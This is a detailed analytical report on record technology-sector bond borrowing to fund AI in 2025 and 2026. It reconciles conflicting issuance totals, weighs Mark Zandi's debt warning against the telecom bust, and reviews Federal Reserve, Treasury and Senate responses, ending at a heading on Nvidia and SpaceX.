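Other published totals for technology borrowing in 2025 range from about $120 billion to more than $428 billion. The largest, from the data firm Dealogic, appears in Reuters' *AI spending spree drives global tech debt issuance to record high* (2025) and covers technology companies worldwide. American companies issued $341.8 billion of it, European companies $49.1 billion and Asian companies $33 billion.

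Dealogic's American total is at least $45 billion higher than the Moody's Analytics total for 2025, even though Dealogic's count ends in the first week of December. Moody's Analytics must therefore leave out something that Dealogic includes, which could be refinancing, junk bonds, convertible notes or a whole group of companies. This modestly supports the idea that the $108.7 billion excludes refinancing, but any of the other omissions could also explain the gap.

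Two counts of investment-grade bonds also disagree. MUFG found that technology companies had sold close to $200 billion publicly by December 12. *Big "Issues" for Big Tech* (Marquette Associates, 2025) put sales by "technology giants" at nearly $240 billion by the end of November. Marquette's total is about $40 billion higher although it stops almost two weeks earlier, so the two counts must use different lists of companies or different rules about currencies.

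| Source of the count | What it covers | Total for 2025 | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealogic, in Reuters | Technology companies worldwide | $428.3 billion | First week of December |
| Dealogic, in Reuters | American technology companies | $341.8 billion | First week of December |
| Moody's Analytics, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | "Technology companies", undefined | Less than $296.6 billion | Full year |
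| Marquette Associates | Investment-grade bonds of large technology companies | Nearly $240 billion | End of November |
| MUFG | Public investment-grade technology bonds, with telecoms separate | Close to $200 billion | December 12 |
| S&P Global | Debt of listed North American information technology companies | $162.2 billion | Full year |
| Bank of America, in Tracy | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $121 billion | Full year |
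| Zandi, in Paoli | The ten largest AI companies | More than $120 billion | Full year, forecast in December |

The last two rows are almost equal, although one covers twice as many companies. This is because Bank of America's $121 billion includes the $27 billion that a joint venture owes for Meta's Louisiana data center. Zandi's total probably doesn't include that debt, since the known bond sales already account for his figure.

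*Hyperscaler bond spreads widen as tech giants issue $121bn in debt* (2025), an Investing.com report on the Bank of America research, gives enough detail to break down the $121 billion. The hyperscalers had sold $81 billion of dollar bonds since September. Subtracting that and the $27 billion for Louisiana leaves $13 billion for earlier sales. Oracle's January bonds account for $7.75 billion of that, and the remaining $5 billion or so must be the dollar part of Alphabet's April sale.

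Fortune (2025) reported the same $121 billion and then mentioned that Amazon had also issued $15 billion. Adding the two to get $136 billion would count Amazon's sale twice. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together sold $80.5 billion of dollar bonds from September onward, so the $81 billion must already include Amazon's sale.

Without the Louisiana debt, the hyperscalers' total falls to about $94 billion. Ren's column put the same five companies at $93 billion on November 11, almost a week before Amazon sold any bonds. The totals are close by coincidence, because Ren's apparently includes about $15 billion of euro bonds that Alphabet sold in April and November, and Amazon's later sale was about the same size. With both the euro bonds and Amazon's sale included, the five companies sold about $108 billion of bonds in the whole year, which matches the sector's $108.7 billion for one quarter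 only by coincidence. The annual total is consistent with the BIS's finding that the hyperscalers' gross bond sales topped $100 billion in 2025, which excludes joint-venture debt because the BIS treats it as a separate kind of "shadow borrowing".

The same breakdown makes it more likely that Zandi counted bonds in foreign currencies. The hyperscalers' and Broadcom's dollar bonds total about $12 billion less than his $120 billion. If he counted only dollar bonds, AMD, Apple, Nvidia and Tesla would have had to sell the remaining $12 billion, which is a lot for those four.

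Analysts disagree on which companies are hyperscalers. One chart in MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025) includes Apple in its top five and leaves out Oracle. A bond count for that group would exclude Oracle's $25.75 billion, more than a quarter of what the usual five raised in dollar bonds.

Some differences come from missing data rather than definitions. The Post put Oracle's bond sales for the year at $25.75 billion, and S&P Global put them at $22.25 billion. The $3.5 billion gap is a September bond that S&P Global missed. If a data firm can miss 14% of a famous borrower's bond sales, the $108.7 billion figure is probably less accurate than its decimal point suggests.

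Another claim in the Post's article is doubtful given the size of the whole market. Kedrosky told Gregg that technology had gone from an "also-ran" to the largest player in investment-grade corporate debt. American investment-grade sales came to $1.7 trillion in 2025, according to Thairath Online's *AI Wave Hits US Capital Markets as Big Tech Rushes to Borrow* (2025). By MUFG's count, technology companies sold about 12% of that. Banks and other financial firms usually sell far more. In January 2026 they accounted for nearly 35% of all bonds sold worldwide, including government bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Global Bond Sales Reach $1 Trillion at Their Fastest Pace Ever* (2026). Kedrosky may have meant the largest borrower outside finance, which is more plausible.

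### Technology bonds and AI bonds

The $108.7 billion includes money that companies can spend on things other than AI, though news reports often mistakenly treated it all as borrowing for AI. Apple, for example, is among the "AI companies" in the Moody's Analytics chart, but the filing to which its spokesperson referred the Post allows it to spend the money on share buybacks.

The stated purpose is not conclusive, however, because money is interchangeable. If a company has $10 billion of cash and wants to spend $10 billion on chips and $10 billion on buybacks, it has to borrow $10 billion. It can tell investors that the bonds are for the buybacks and pay for the chips in cash, or the other way around, and it ends up with the same debt. It would not have needed to borrow if it had dropped either plan. For Apple, whose stated plans mention buybacks first, calling the debt "AI borrowing" is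 a stretch. The label is fairer for Meta, which Moody's ranked first among large technology companies in its use of debt for data centers, although Meta also pays dividends and buys back shares.

Much AI borrowing also takes place outside the technology sector. According to Semafor's *Corporate debt issuance nears record highs on AI investment* (2025), about 30% of the $1.7 trillion of bonds sold in 2025 related to AI, including energy projects. Semafor called the $1.7 trillion a global total, but it is the American investment-grade figure. Thirty percent of it is about $510 billion, more than two and a half times MUFG's total for technology companies. If both numbers are right, over $300 billion of "AI-related" bonds came from companies that MUFG does not class as technology. Power companies that supply data centers are the most likely issuers, though such a broad definition may also include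 firms that would have borrowed anyway.

The $108.7 billion therefore overstates the bonds that technology companies sold to pay for AI. It also greatly understates all the debt that depends on AI paying off, because it leaves out most of the power companies and probably the private loans. The understatement matters more for Zandi's warning, since a power company that borrowed to serve a data center could also lose money if demand for AI is lower than expected.

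The total also combines very safe borrowers with riskier ones. HSBC analysts quoted by Quartz said that well over half of the investment-grade bonds US technology companies sold in the second half of 2025 came from issuers rated A or higher. The rest came from companies rated in the BBB range, such as Oracle. Every dollar of debt counts equally toward the record, although investors charged Oracle noticeably more than Alphabet to borrow.

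### The first two weeks of 2026

The Post presented the $15.5 billion that technology companies issued in early January as a sign that the trend was continuing. Over two weeks, that is $7.75 billion a week, which would come to about $101 billion in a 13-week quarter. That would be slightly below the record and nearly double the total for the third quarter of 2025.

Such a projection is weak because a few very large sales make up most of a quarter's total, and they rarely come at the start. Large companies usually avoid selling bonds in the weeks before they report their results. Meta sold its $30 billion the day after its October report. The same calculation in mid-October would have missed all $62.5 billion of the dollar bonds that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon later sold. Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree to fund AI* (2026), using data from the research firm PitchBook, put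 the hyperscalers' bond sales for the whole quarter at about $60 billion, more than half of the sector's record.

The $15.5 billion of bonds that technology companies sold in the first two weeks of January 2026 seems to have come entirely from companies other than the hyperscalers. By February 17 the hyperscalers had sold $45 billion of bonds in the United States that year, according to Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds* (2026), again citing PitchBook. Two February sales account for all of it: Oracle raised $25 billion on February 2, and Alphabet raised $20 billion a week later.

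Adding the $45 billion to the $15.5 billion gives at least $60.5 billion in the first 47 days of 2026. At that pace, sales over 13 weeks would have totaled about $117 billion, breaking the record. This projection is no more reliable than the first, and two bond sales account for most of the difference between them.

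## Zandi's warning and the first official responses, December 2025 to May 2026

Zandi began warning about technology companies' debt roughly seven weeks before the Post reported the record. In the first week of December 2025, he posted on LinkedIn his $120 billion forecast for the ten largest AI companies. Readers asked how this compared with the internet boom of the late 1990s, and he answered on LinkedIn and X on December 7.

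Zandi wrote that borrowing by AI companies was "a mounting potential threat to the financial system and broader economy." But he wrote, as Paoli reported, that it "won't be their downfall." He expected trouble only if the companies fell short of investors' expectations and their share prices dropped, in which case "their debts could quickly become a problem."

The Post interviewed Zandi in January for an article that The Inquirer reprinted. "It's a lot of debt, and a lot of it all of a sudden," he said. The article left out his December qualification, so his warning about the financial system sounded blunter than before. Zandi does not appear to have publicly withdrawn or expanded the warning since.

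### From bond sales to a weaker economy

Zandi's remarks cover the beginning and end of the argument better than the middle. This table separates his claims from the steps a reader has to fill in.

| Step | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| AI companies are borrowing a great deal, and suddenly | Zandi, January |
| Much of it is additional debt and does not replace old bonds | Zandi, December |
| The companies fall short of investors' expectations | Zandi, December, as a possibility |
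| The shortfall is in earnings from AI | Reconstruction |
| Share prices fall | Zandi, December, as a possibility |
| The debt becomes a problem | Zandi, December |
| The companies struggle to carry or refinance it | Reconstruction |
| Lenders lose money | Reconstruction |
| The financial system is at risk | Zandi, December and January |
| Lenders cut back, and companies and households spend less | Reconstruction |
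| The wider economy suffers | Zandi, December and January |

A lower share price can make debt a problem even though the company owes the same interest as before, probably because the company has more difficulty raising money. New shares bring in less, and lenders want a wider spread because the company is worth less compared with its debt. For a company with $30 billion of debt and shares worth $70 billion, debt is 30% of the total. If the share price halves, debt rises to 46%. For a company with $60 billion of debt and shares worth $1 trillion, the same fall would raise debt only from 6% to 11%.

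Long fixed-rate bonds also give a company more time to repay its debt. The interest on Amazon's November bonds, some of which mature in 2065, is fixed and would not change if its shares had a bad year. Zandi's word "quickly" therefore fits companies that have to keep borrowing to finish their projects, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, much better than Amazon or Alphabet.

The bonds sold in the record quarter are also too small a sum to threaten the financial system by themselves. They equal about 0.6% of the $17.2 trillion of corporate and foreign bonds in the Federal Reserve's accounts. A crisis would also require losses on other AI debt, and probably a large fall in share prices. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) valued US public equities at $83 trillion at the end of 2025. A 10% fall would erase $8.3 trillion, about 76 times the value of the quarter's technology bonds.

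### The dot-com companies and the telecoms

Zandi pointed out that the internet companies of the late 1990s had little debt and raised money from venture capital and share sales. When those companies failed, their shareholders bore most of the losses. He also saw little evidence that bank loans or other credit had taken the place of bonds, according to *Moody’s senior economist flags AI companies ‘mounting threat’ to the economy*.

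But the internet companies needed networks, and telecom companies borrowed heavily to build them. In the five years after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, telecoms invested more than $500 billion in fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks, mostly with borrowed money, according to Quartz. American telecoms sold more than $500 billion of bonds between 1996 and 2001. The dot-com boom's debt-funded telecom build-out is therefore a closer parallel to data centers than the internet companies are.

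According to Finbold, Zandi claimed in his December 7 post that AI borrowing "far exceeds" the level internet and telecom companies reached. That is doubtful. The telecoms sold $500 billion of bonds over six years, which averages about $83 billion a year, or roughly $160 billion in 2025 dollars. The whole technology sector sold more than that in 2025, perhaps $250 billion, but Zandi's ten AI companies sold less. The technology sector's 2025 sales were about 0.8% of GDP, compared with an average of about 0.9% for the telecoms.

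The telecoms built far more capacity than their customers needed. WorldCom, one of the largest, helped spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown almost 160-fold in two years rather than fourfold.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion. WorldCom's bondholders eventually received 35.7 cents on the dollar, in bonds and shares of its successor. Across the telecom sector, bond investors recovered just over 20% of their money. Moody's found that 9.98% of companies with junk ratings defaulted in 2001, the peak for that period. Telecoms were the largest source of such defaults every year from 2000 through 2004.

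That default rate covers junk-rated companies in every industry, so it is not a guide to what might happen to Alphabet or Microsoft. Still, an investment-grade rating does not guarantee that a company will avoid default. WorldCom kept its investment-grade rating until May 2002, about ten weeks before it went bankrupt.

Cash flow is the biggest difference between the telecoms and the technology companies. Many of the telecoms never made a profit. Bank of America expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to bring in $577 billion from operations in 2025 and to owe $433 billion, Quartz reported. In principle, they could repay that debt with nine months of operating cash, down from more than eleven months in 2023, because their cash flow had grown faster than their debt. The fund manager M&G expected some hyperscalers to have debt of 0.4 to 0.7 times their annual earnings even after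 the new borrowing, compared with just under three times for the average investment-grade company.

The hyperscalers' low liabilities relative to their assets are less reassuring. WorldCom listed $107 billion of assets when it failed, more than two and a half times its debt, and its bondholders still lost almost two-thirds of their money. Its accounts were fraudulent, and buyers had little use for surplus network capacity. Data centers could also sell for much less than they cost if too many companies build them.

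Oracle looks more like a telecom than the other four do. It would need 7.4 years of operating income to pay off its debt, according to Quartz, while investment-grade companies typically need no more than 3.5. In November 2025, Barclays analysts advised investors to hold less of Oracle's debt and warned that its rating could fall to BBB-, one step above junk.

The assets also differ in how long they last. George Calhoun, a professor at Stevens Institute of Technology, told Paoli that much of the hardware from the wireless and internet build-outs still runs. Computer hardware makes up most of the cost of an AI data center, and newer chips could make that hardware uncompetitive before the owner has paid for it.

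Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with a ten-year bond that has a 5% coupon. It will pay $5 billion in interest and repay the $10 billion, or $15 billion in total. Ignoring any return on money set aside for the repayment, the chips would have to bring in $2.5 billion a year after running costs if they earn money for six years, or $5 billion a year if they last only three. A hyperscaler could cover a shortfall from its other businesses, but a company that only rents out chips could not.

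Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, was more optimistic. He told Paoli that bonds are the "cheapest and cleanest" way to fund a build-out that could last more than a decade, and that investors now see the big technology companies as "quasi-utility names." Investors who think this way are probably underestimating the risk. A utility's power lines last for decades, and regulators often let it charge customers enough to cover their cost, but Meta has no such arrangement for its chips.

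The telecom bust is weaker evidence for the last part of Zandi's argument. Bondholders lost most of their money, but the recession lasted only from March to November 2001, and Global Crossing and WorldCom failed after it ended. No large American bank collapsed. Before the 2008 crisis, by contrast, banks had borrowed heavily to buy mortgage debt, and their losses spread to their lenders. If AI debt goes bad, the wider damage will depend a lot on how much its owners have themselves borrowed.

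### Federal Reserve staff and policymakers in January

Federal Reserve staff told policymakers at their January 27–28 meeting, days after the Post's article appeared, that the risk from business and household debt was "moderate," according to minutes released in February (Federal Reserve, 2026). That was milder than the "notable" they gave the financial system as a whole or the "elevated" they gave asset prices. They expected AI investment to bring more borrowing but thought companies could handle it, because most technology firms had little debt and total corporate debt had grown slowly. *AI hyperscalers have room for 'elevated debt issuance'* (Ma, 2025) reported that Bank of America's analysts had also concluded in December that the hyperscalers had plenty of room to borrow.

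The staff's "muted" debt growth and Zandi's "all of a sudden" can be reconciled because total corporate debt was growing slowly while a few companies' debt was growing fast. By the Federal Reserve's count, outstanding investment-grade corporate bonds grew by 2.9% in 2025, or roughly $233 billion, while GDP grew by 5.4%. The hyperscalers sold about $94 billion of dollar bonds that year, equal to 40% of the increase, although some of the money went to repaying old debt.

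Ma correctly took the minutes to mean that the staff were less worried about technology debt than about share prices. But their view is similar to Zandi's, since he also expected debt to become a problem only after share prices fell. The staff and Zandi disagree mainly about how well the companies would cope afterward.

The staff also found that life insurers and hedge funds were highly leveraged, with large assets or market positions relative to their capital. The insurers' leverage matters because they are among the largest owners of corporate bonds. Banks had ample capital by regulators' measures, which makes a repeat of 2008 less likely.

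Some policymakers at the meeting were more concerned than the staff. They listed increased debt financing among the AI sector's potential weaknesses, along with high share prices and the concentration of business in a few firms. A few wanted the Fed to monitor AI projects that raise money in "opaque private markets." Several mentioned private credit's links to insurers and banks. The minutes do not identify the speakers, but the words "some" and "a few" suggest they were in the minority.

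### Slok's argument about the supply of bonds

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, worried instead that the hyperscalers might make borrowing more expensive for everyone else even if they repaid every dollar. In a January 10 note, *Growing IG Issuance Will Put Upward Pressure on Rates and Credit Spreads* (2026), he compared ten banks' forecasts for investment-grade bond sales in 2026, which ranged from $1.6 trillion to $2.25 trillion, and asked who would buy the extra bonds.

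Investors with a fixed amount of money have to give up something else to buy them. If they buy fewer Treasuries, the government has to offer higher yields, and other borrowers' costs rise too. If investors buy fewer mortgage bonds instead, home buyers pay more. Slok expected higher interest rates and wider credit spreads during 2026. (Apollo is a large lender itself and earns more on new loans when spreads widen, though that does not make him wrong.)

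The U.S. government borrowed $601 billion in the last three months of 2025, according to Ma (2026) in *As U.S. debt soars past $38 trillion, the flood of corporate bonds*. That was more than five times the record amount technology companies raised that quarter, but $110 billion less than the government borrowed in the same months of 2024. The drop was slightly larger than the technology companies' bond sales, which may be one reason investors absorbed the bonds so easily.

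Ma also reported a longer-term change that supports Slok. Foreign governments, which tend to buy Treasuries whatever the yield, owned more than 40% of them in the early 2010s and now own less than 15%. The investors who replaced them care more about returns, so they are more likely to switch to corporate bonds that pay better.

Slok's later figures overstate how much new money investors need to find. In Apollo's *$14 Trillion in IG Supply Coming to the Market* (2026), he reached $14 trillion by adding $10 trillion of maturing government debt, a $2 trillion deficit and about $2 trillion of corporate bonds. But investors who own the maturing debt get $10 trillion back and can reinvest it. If only about a third of the corporate bonds add to debt, as Barclays estimated for 2025, investors need about $2.7 trillion of new money. The deficit accounts for roughly three-quarters of that. Quartz reported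 a UBS forecast that the hyperscalers would issue up to $240 billion of public debt in 2026, which would be about 9% of the $2.7 trillion.

Bond sales also understate the pressure on long-term rates. Many data-center loans have floating rates, and the borrowers use swaps to exchange them for fixed ones. Someone else then has to take on the fixed-rate exposure, much as if the borrower had sold a long-term bond. The Dallas Fed reported anecdotal estimates from market participants that these swaps had the same effect in the fourth quarter of 2025 as selling $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds. That is almost half the size of the quarter's record technology bond sales.

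In the first months of 2026, the evidence for Slok's prediction was mixed. Credit spreads were near their tightest since the 1990s in January, according to Axios' *Companies rush to refinance as credit looks good* (2026), and the Fed found them roughly unchanged in April. Treasury yields rose modestly, but the Fed attributed that market's volatility partly to geopolitical tensions. 30-year yields had risen about 0.4 percentage points since the start of the year when TwentyFour Asset Management wrote *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*. The paper concluded that hyperscaler bonds were adding to the pressure on yields but that government deficits were the main cause, which seems right because the government borrows much more.

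Slok's case became stronger in the summer as demand weakened. Investors ordered nearly $5 of hyperscaler bonds for every $1 on sale in February but less than $2 by July, according to Apollo (2026).

### The senators' letter to Bessent

On January 22, the day before the Post's article, four Democratic senators wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about AI debt. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, signed the letter with Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith. They addressed Bessent as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that Congress created after the 2008 crisis to identify threats to the financial system.

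House members had already tried something similar in a letter of November 20, 2025, asking FSOC to set up a working group on the risks of AI investment and to brief them within 90 days (Rep. Foster's office, 2025). Bessent announced an AI working group in December, but its purpose was broader. According to FedScoop, FSOC's annual report recommended that agencies use the group to find "regulatory impediments" to banks and other financial firms adopting AI.

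The senators wanted the working group to open a formal investigation into AI debt. They asked it to collect information from banks, insurers, private credit funds and real estate trusts, and to work with the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury that can compel financial firms to hand over data. They gave Bessent until February 13 to confirm that the investigation had begun, according to their letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

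Their letter also supplies intermediate steps missing from Zandi's argument, although it does not mention him. They expected specialist data-center companies such as CoreWeave to fail first, because they have no other business to support them. Private credit funds and other lenders would take losses. Investors would then lower their expectations for the whole AI sector, and short-term lenders to exposed funds might demand their money back. The funds would have to sell assets at low prices, credit would shrink, and companies unconnected to AI would cut jobs.

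The senators' best evidence was CoreWeave, which had borrowed more than $14 billion. The annual cost of insuring its debt rose by about 2.8 percentage points between September and November 2025, to around 6.4%. The rule of thumb that gave Oracle a 2.6% chance of default per year implies almost 11% for CoreWeave, and the same caution applies. The cost of insuring Microsoft's debt also rose, from about 0.20% in mid-October to 0.34% in early December, but that implies a default risk of only about 0.6% a year.

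The senators were also right to worry about how closely the companies depend on one another. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, sells it chips and has promised to pay through 2032 for any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. OpenAI is a major CoreWeave customer and received CoreWeave shares as part of its deal. If demand for AI falls, Nvidia could lose sales, lose money on its CoreWeave shares and have to pay for unused capacity at the same time.

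They used revenue figures less carefully. They compared about $400 billion of AI spending in 2025 with perhaps $60 billion of AI revenue and concluded that the companies were not earning enough to repay their debt. That is a serious problem for CoreWeave, but the comparison leaves out Meta's and Alphabet's advertising income. It also counts the full cost of equipment that should last several years against one year of revenue.

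Bessent does not appear to have given the confirmation the senators asked for. FSOC did discuss the subject on March 25, when Treasury staff briefed members on AI investment and private credit. The members "noted the resilience of the financial system," according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the meeting, which mentions no investigation. In an April speech, Warren called the parallels with 2008 "striking," according to the Senate Banking Committee.

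On June 10, Warren and Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), which would require the Office of Financial Research to collect the data. The next day, Warren's side complained in a statement on the Senate Banking Committee website that the Treasury had "failed to confirm" an investigation. FSOC heard from its AI working group on July 15 and discussed AI's effects on capital markets, but the Treasury again reported no investigation of AI debt.

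### The Federal Reserve's May report

In May, using data up to April 23, the Federal Reserve's staff still described the risk from business and household debt as moderate. Adjusted for inflation, business debt had shrunk at an annual rate of about 1% in the second half of 2025, even though technology companies sold a record amount of bonds in the fourth quarter. The largest cloud companies sold almost $100 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first quarter of 2026. Investors were eager to buy them, but spreads widened noticeably for technology companies with junk ratings.

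The clearest signs of stress were in private credit. Some funds let investors withdraw money every quarter, usually up to 5% of the fund's value. Early in 2026, a number of these funds received requests for much more, and most managers held withdrawals to the 5% limit. Investors were worried about several high-profile defaults, and they feared that AI might take business from software companies, the funds' largest group of borrowers.

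These investors were worried that AI would work too well, whereas Zandi had worried that it would disappoint investors. A fund that lends to both software companies and data centers could lose money either way, although it is unlikely to suffer both kinds of loss in full at once.

The Fed considered the risk from withdrawals limited. The ten largest of these funds had enough cash and bank credit to meet withdrawals at the 5% limit for at least three quarters. But because the funds lend to riskier companies and rely on bank credit, their losses could reach the banks. Banks may own few corporate bonds, but by the end of 2025 they had committed to lend $2.6 trillion to other financial firms, about a quarter of it to private equity, private credit and similar funds.

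The report also includes a survey in which staff at the New York Fed asked investors, bankers and other market professionals about the biggest risks over the next 12 to 18 months. In March and April 2026, after war broke out between the United States and Iran, 75% named geopolitical risks and 70% an oil shock. The share naming private credit rose from 22% in the fall of 2025 to 50%.

The share of respondents who named AI also rose, from 30% in the fall to 50% in the spring. Respondents mentioned debt-funded capital spending, but also high share prices and job losses, so the increase does not measure concern about debt alone. The survey is also small, with about seven of 23 people naming AI in the fall and ten of 20 in the spring.

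## Borrowing passes the record, January to September 2026

Technology companies almost certainly broke the $108.7 billion record in the very next quarter. Moody's Analytics does not appear to have published a later quarterly figure, so the evidence comes from adding up individual sales. Three hyperscalers sold bonds between January and March, and their total in all currencies, in billions of dollars, is already above the record:

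Oracle 25 + Alphabet 31.5 + Amazon 53.8 = 110.3

Moody's Analytics had also counted $15.5 billion in the first two weeks of January, before any of these sales, which brings the total to about $126 billion. By that count, borrowing passed the record in the second week of March, when Amazon sold its bonds. If Moody's Analytics includes only dollar bonds, the total drops to $97.5 billion. Other technology companies, which had sold $15.5 billion in the first two weeks of the quarter, would then have had to sell about $11 billion more in the remaining eleven to pass the record.

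Refinancing probably doesn't change the result. Amazon owed $58 billion at the end of October 2025 and $122 billion after its March sale, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). It sold about $69 billion of bonds over that period, so only about $5 billion could have replaced old debt.

Across the whole market, American investment-grade bond sales reached $658 billion in the first quarter, according to MUFG's *Resilient USD Issuance Markets Post Record First Quarter* (2026). That was second only to the $724 billion sold in spring 2020. The three hyperscalers' dollar bonds made up about 12% of the first-quarter total.

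### The sales behind the totals

Published totals for 2026 range from $132 billion to $244 billion, but most of them describe the same few sales.

| Sale | Dollar bonds ($ billion) | Other currencies ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, February | 25 | – |
| Alphabet, February | 20 | 11.5 |
| Amazon, March | 37 | 16.8 |
| Meta, April 30 | 25 | – |
| Alphabet and Amazon, April and May | – | about 24 |
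| Amazon, June | – | about 10 |
| Nvidia, June | 25 | – |
| SpaceX, June | 25 | – |
| Amazon, July | 25 | – |
| Total | 182 | about 62 |

The grand total matches the $244 billion that TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) gives for these six companies up to July 9. The dollar column matches the $182 billion Fitch figure in The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says* (2026). Without Nvidia and SpaceX, the dollar bonds total $132 billion, the same as Baynes's figure for the five hyperscalers to the end of July. Microsoft contributed nothing to any of these totals.

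Bank of America estimated the hyperscalers' total at $194 billion, including bonds in foreign currencies (Gerut, 2026, *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*). J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout* gives that figure for the first six months of the year, but the total reaches $194 billion only with Amazon's July sale. At the end of June it was about $169 billion.

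The six companies sold about $109 billion in the second quarter, enough to match the old record on their own. This result is less certain than the first quarter's because it depends on SpaceX. Moody's Analytics might not class a rocket company as technology, although SpaceX also owns the AI company xAI. SpaceX also planned to use its bonds to refinance a temporary bridge loan, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*. A count that excludes refinancing could therefore leave those bonds out. The other five companies sold about $84 billion, so without SpaceX the rest of the sector would have had to sell about $25 billion to match the record.

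The third quarter was probably much quieter. The counts clearly show only two large hyperscaler sales, Amazon's $25 billion in July and its $5.8 billion of sterling bonds in September. By then the hyperscalers had sold more than $200 billion in the year, according to LSEG data in Euronext's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale*. Unless that total was well above $200 billion, they sold little else over the summer.

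By July 9, the six companies' bond sales and the $15.5 billion from early January totaled about $260 billion, roughly what the whole sector sold in 2025. This $260 billion was about $37 billion less than the inflation-adjusted total for 2021.

Sources disagree about how much Meta and Oracle borrowed in 2026. The five hyperscalers had sold $159 billion of bonds by the end of May, according to Dealogic data in *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (Duprey, 2026). *Insight into the Rise of Corporate Bond Issuances* (Value the Markets, 2026) lists $57 billion for Amazon, $52 billion for Alphabet, $30 billion for Meta and $18 billion for Oracle, which adds up to $157 billion. But its figures for Meta and Oracle match the sizes of their 2025 sales. Meta's SEC filing (2026) lists six bonds totaling $25 billion, and its cash flow statement shows no other long-term borrowing in the first half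 of the year. Oracle also sold $25 billion. Correcting both figures brings the total to $159 billion, the same as Dealogic's.

Duprey compares the $159 billion with $108 billion for all of 2025, an increase of 47%. Using Bank of America's better-known figure of $121 billion for 2025, the increase would be 31%. The $108 billion is the fairer comparison, because the $121 billion includes the Louisiana joint venture's debt.

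Broader counts are much higher. Ajmera (2026) reported for Reuters that Morgan Stanley found nearly $236 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by May 31, four times as much as a year earlier, and forecast about $570 billion for the full year.

### Oracle's single sale and Alphabet's 100-year bond

Oracle's debt had traded like junk bonds for weeks before its February sale, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). The day before the sale, Oracle announced that in 2026 it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion, about half from shares and share-like securities, and would sell investment-grade bonds only once. The plan meant that more shareholders' money would absorb losses before lenders did. It also removed the fear that Oracle would soon sell more bonds at a higher yield.

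Investors ordered as much as $126 billion of the bonds, about five times the amount on offer, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). Clegg, the Allspring trader, said that large AI financings had been the market's "bogeyman" and that the sale had ended that fear. But in July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- as its data centers used up cash.

A week after Oracle's sale, Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar bonds, followed by £5.5 billion in sterling and 3.055 billion Swiss francs. The sterling sale included £1 billion of bonds that mature in 2126, with a coupon of 6.125%. No major technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola in 1997. Investors, mainly pension funds and insurers, ordered nearly ten times the amount available, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

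Reports of the spread on Alphabet's 100-year bond differ because they use different British government bonds, or gilts, as the benchmark. Alphabet paid about 120 basis points more than the yield on a ten-year gilt but only 70 more than the yield on a 30-year gilt, which is closer in maturity to its bond. City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* gives the 70-point figure.

Nearly all of the value of Alphabet's 100-year bond comes from the interest. At a yield of 6.125%, each £1,000 that Alphabet must repay in 2126 is worth about £2.60 today, and the first 12 years of coupons make up half of the price. If the market yield rises by one percentage point, the bond loses about 14% of its value, compared with 12% for a 30-year bond with the same coupon. The buyers are relying on Alphabet to pay for a few decades, much as they would with a 30-year bond. Pension funds and insurers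 also need long bonds to match what they will owe, so their demand for the bond is weak evidence about AI's prospects.

### Amazon in five currencies

Amazon raised $37 billion in dollar bonds in March and €14.5 billion in euro bonds a day later. Together they totaled $53.8 billion, passing Verizon's $49 billion sale in 2013 as the largest corporate bond sale ever. The dollar bonds mature in two to 50 years, and the longest paid 130 basis points over Treasuries, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*.

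Oil prices had just jumped by 30% because of the war in the Middle East when Amazon sold its bonds, and no company had sold new bonds in the United States the day before. Investors still ordered $158 billion across the two currencies. Amazon wanted part of the money it raised to buy a stake in OpenAI, in which it planned to invest up to $50 billion. OpenAI is also a major customer of Amazon's cloud business, so if demand for AI fell, Amazon could lose both sales and the value of its stake, much as Nvidia could with CoreWeave.

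Amazon sold Swiss franc bonds in May and C$14 billion of Canadian dollar bonds in June, the largest corporate sale in that market's history. In September it sold sterling bonds. Alphabet also returned to the bond market in May, selling €9 billion of euro bonds as well as Canadian dollar bonds, according to an SEC filing by Alphabet (2026). Borrowing abroad reaches new investors and leaves fewer bonds for dollar investors to buy. J.P. Morgan Asset Management saw this borrowing as a tacit admission that American demand would not comfortably be enough.

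Meta sold $25 billion of bonds, all in dollars, with coupons from 4.55% for five years to 6.45% for 40. It spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 but bought none in the first half of 2026, according to its second-quarter results. Its free cash flow fell to $784 million in the second quarter, from $8.5 billion a year earlier. In 2025 the large technology companies could have avoided borrowing by returning less cash to shareholders, but in 2026 Meta borrowed even though it had stopped its buybacks.

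### Nvidia and SpaceX in June

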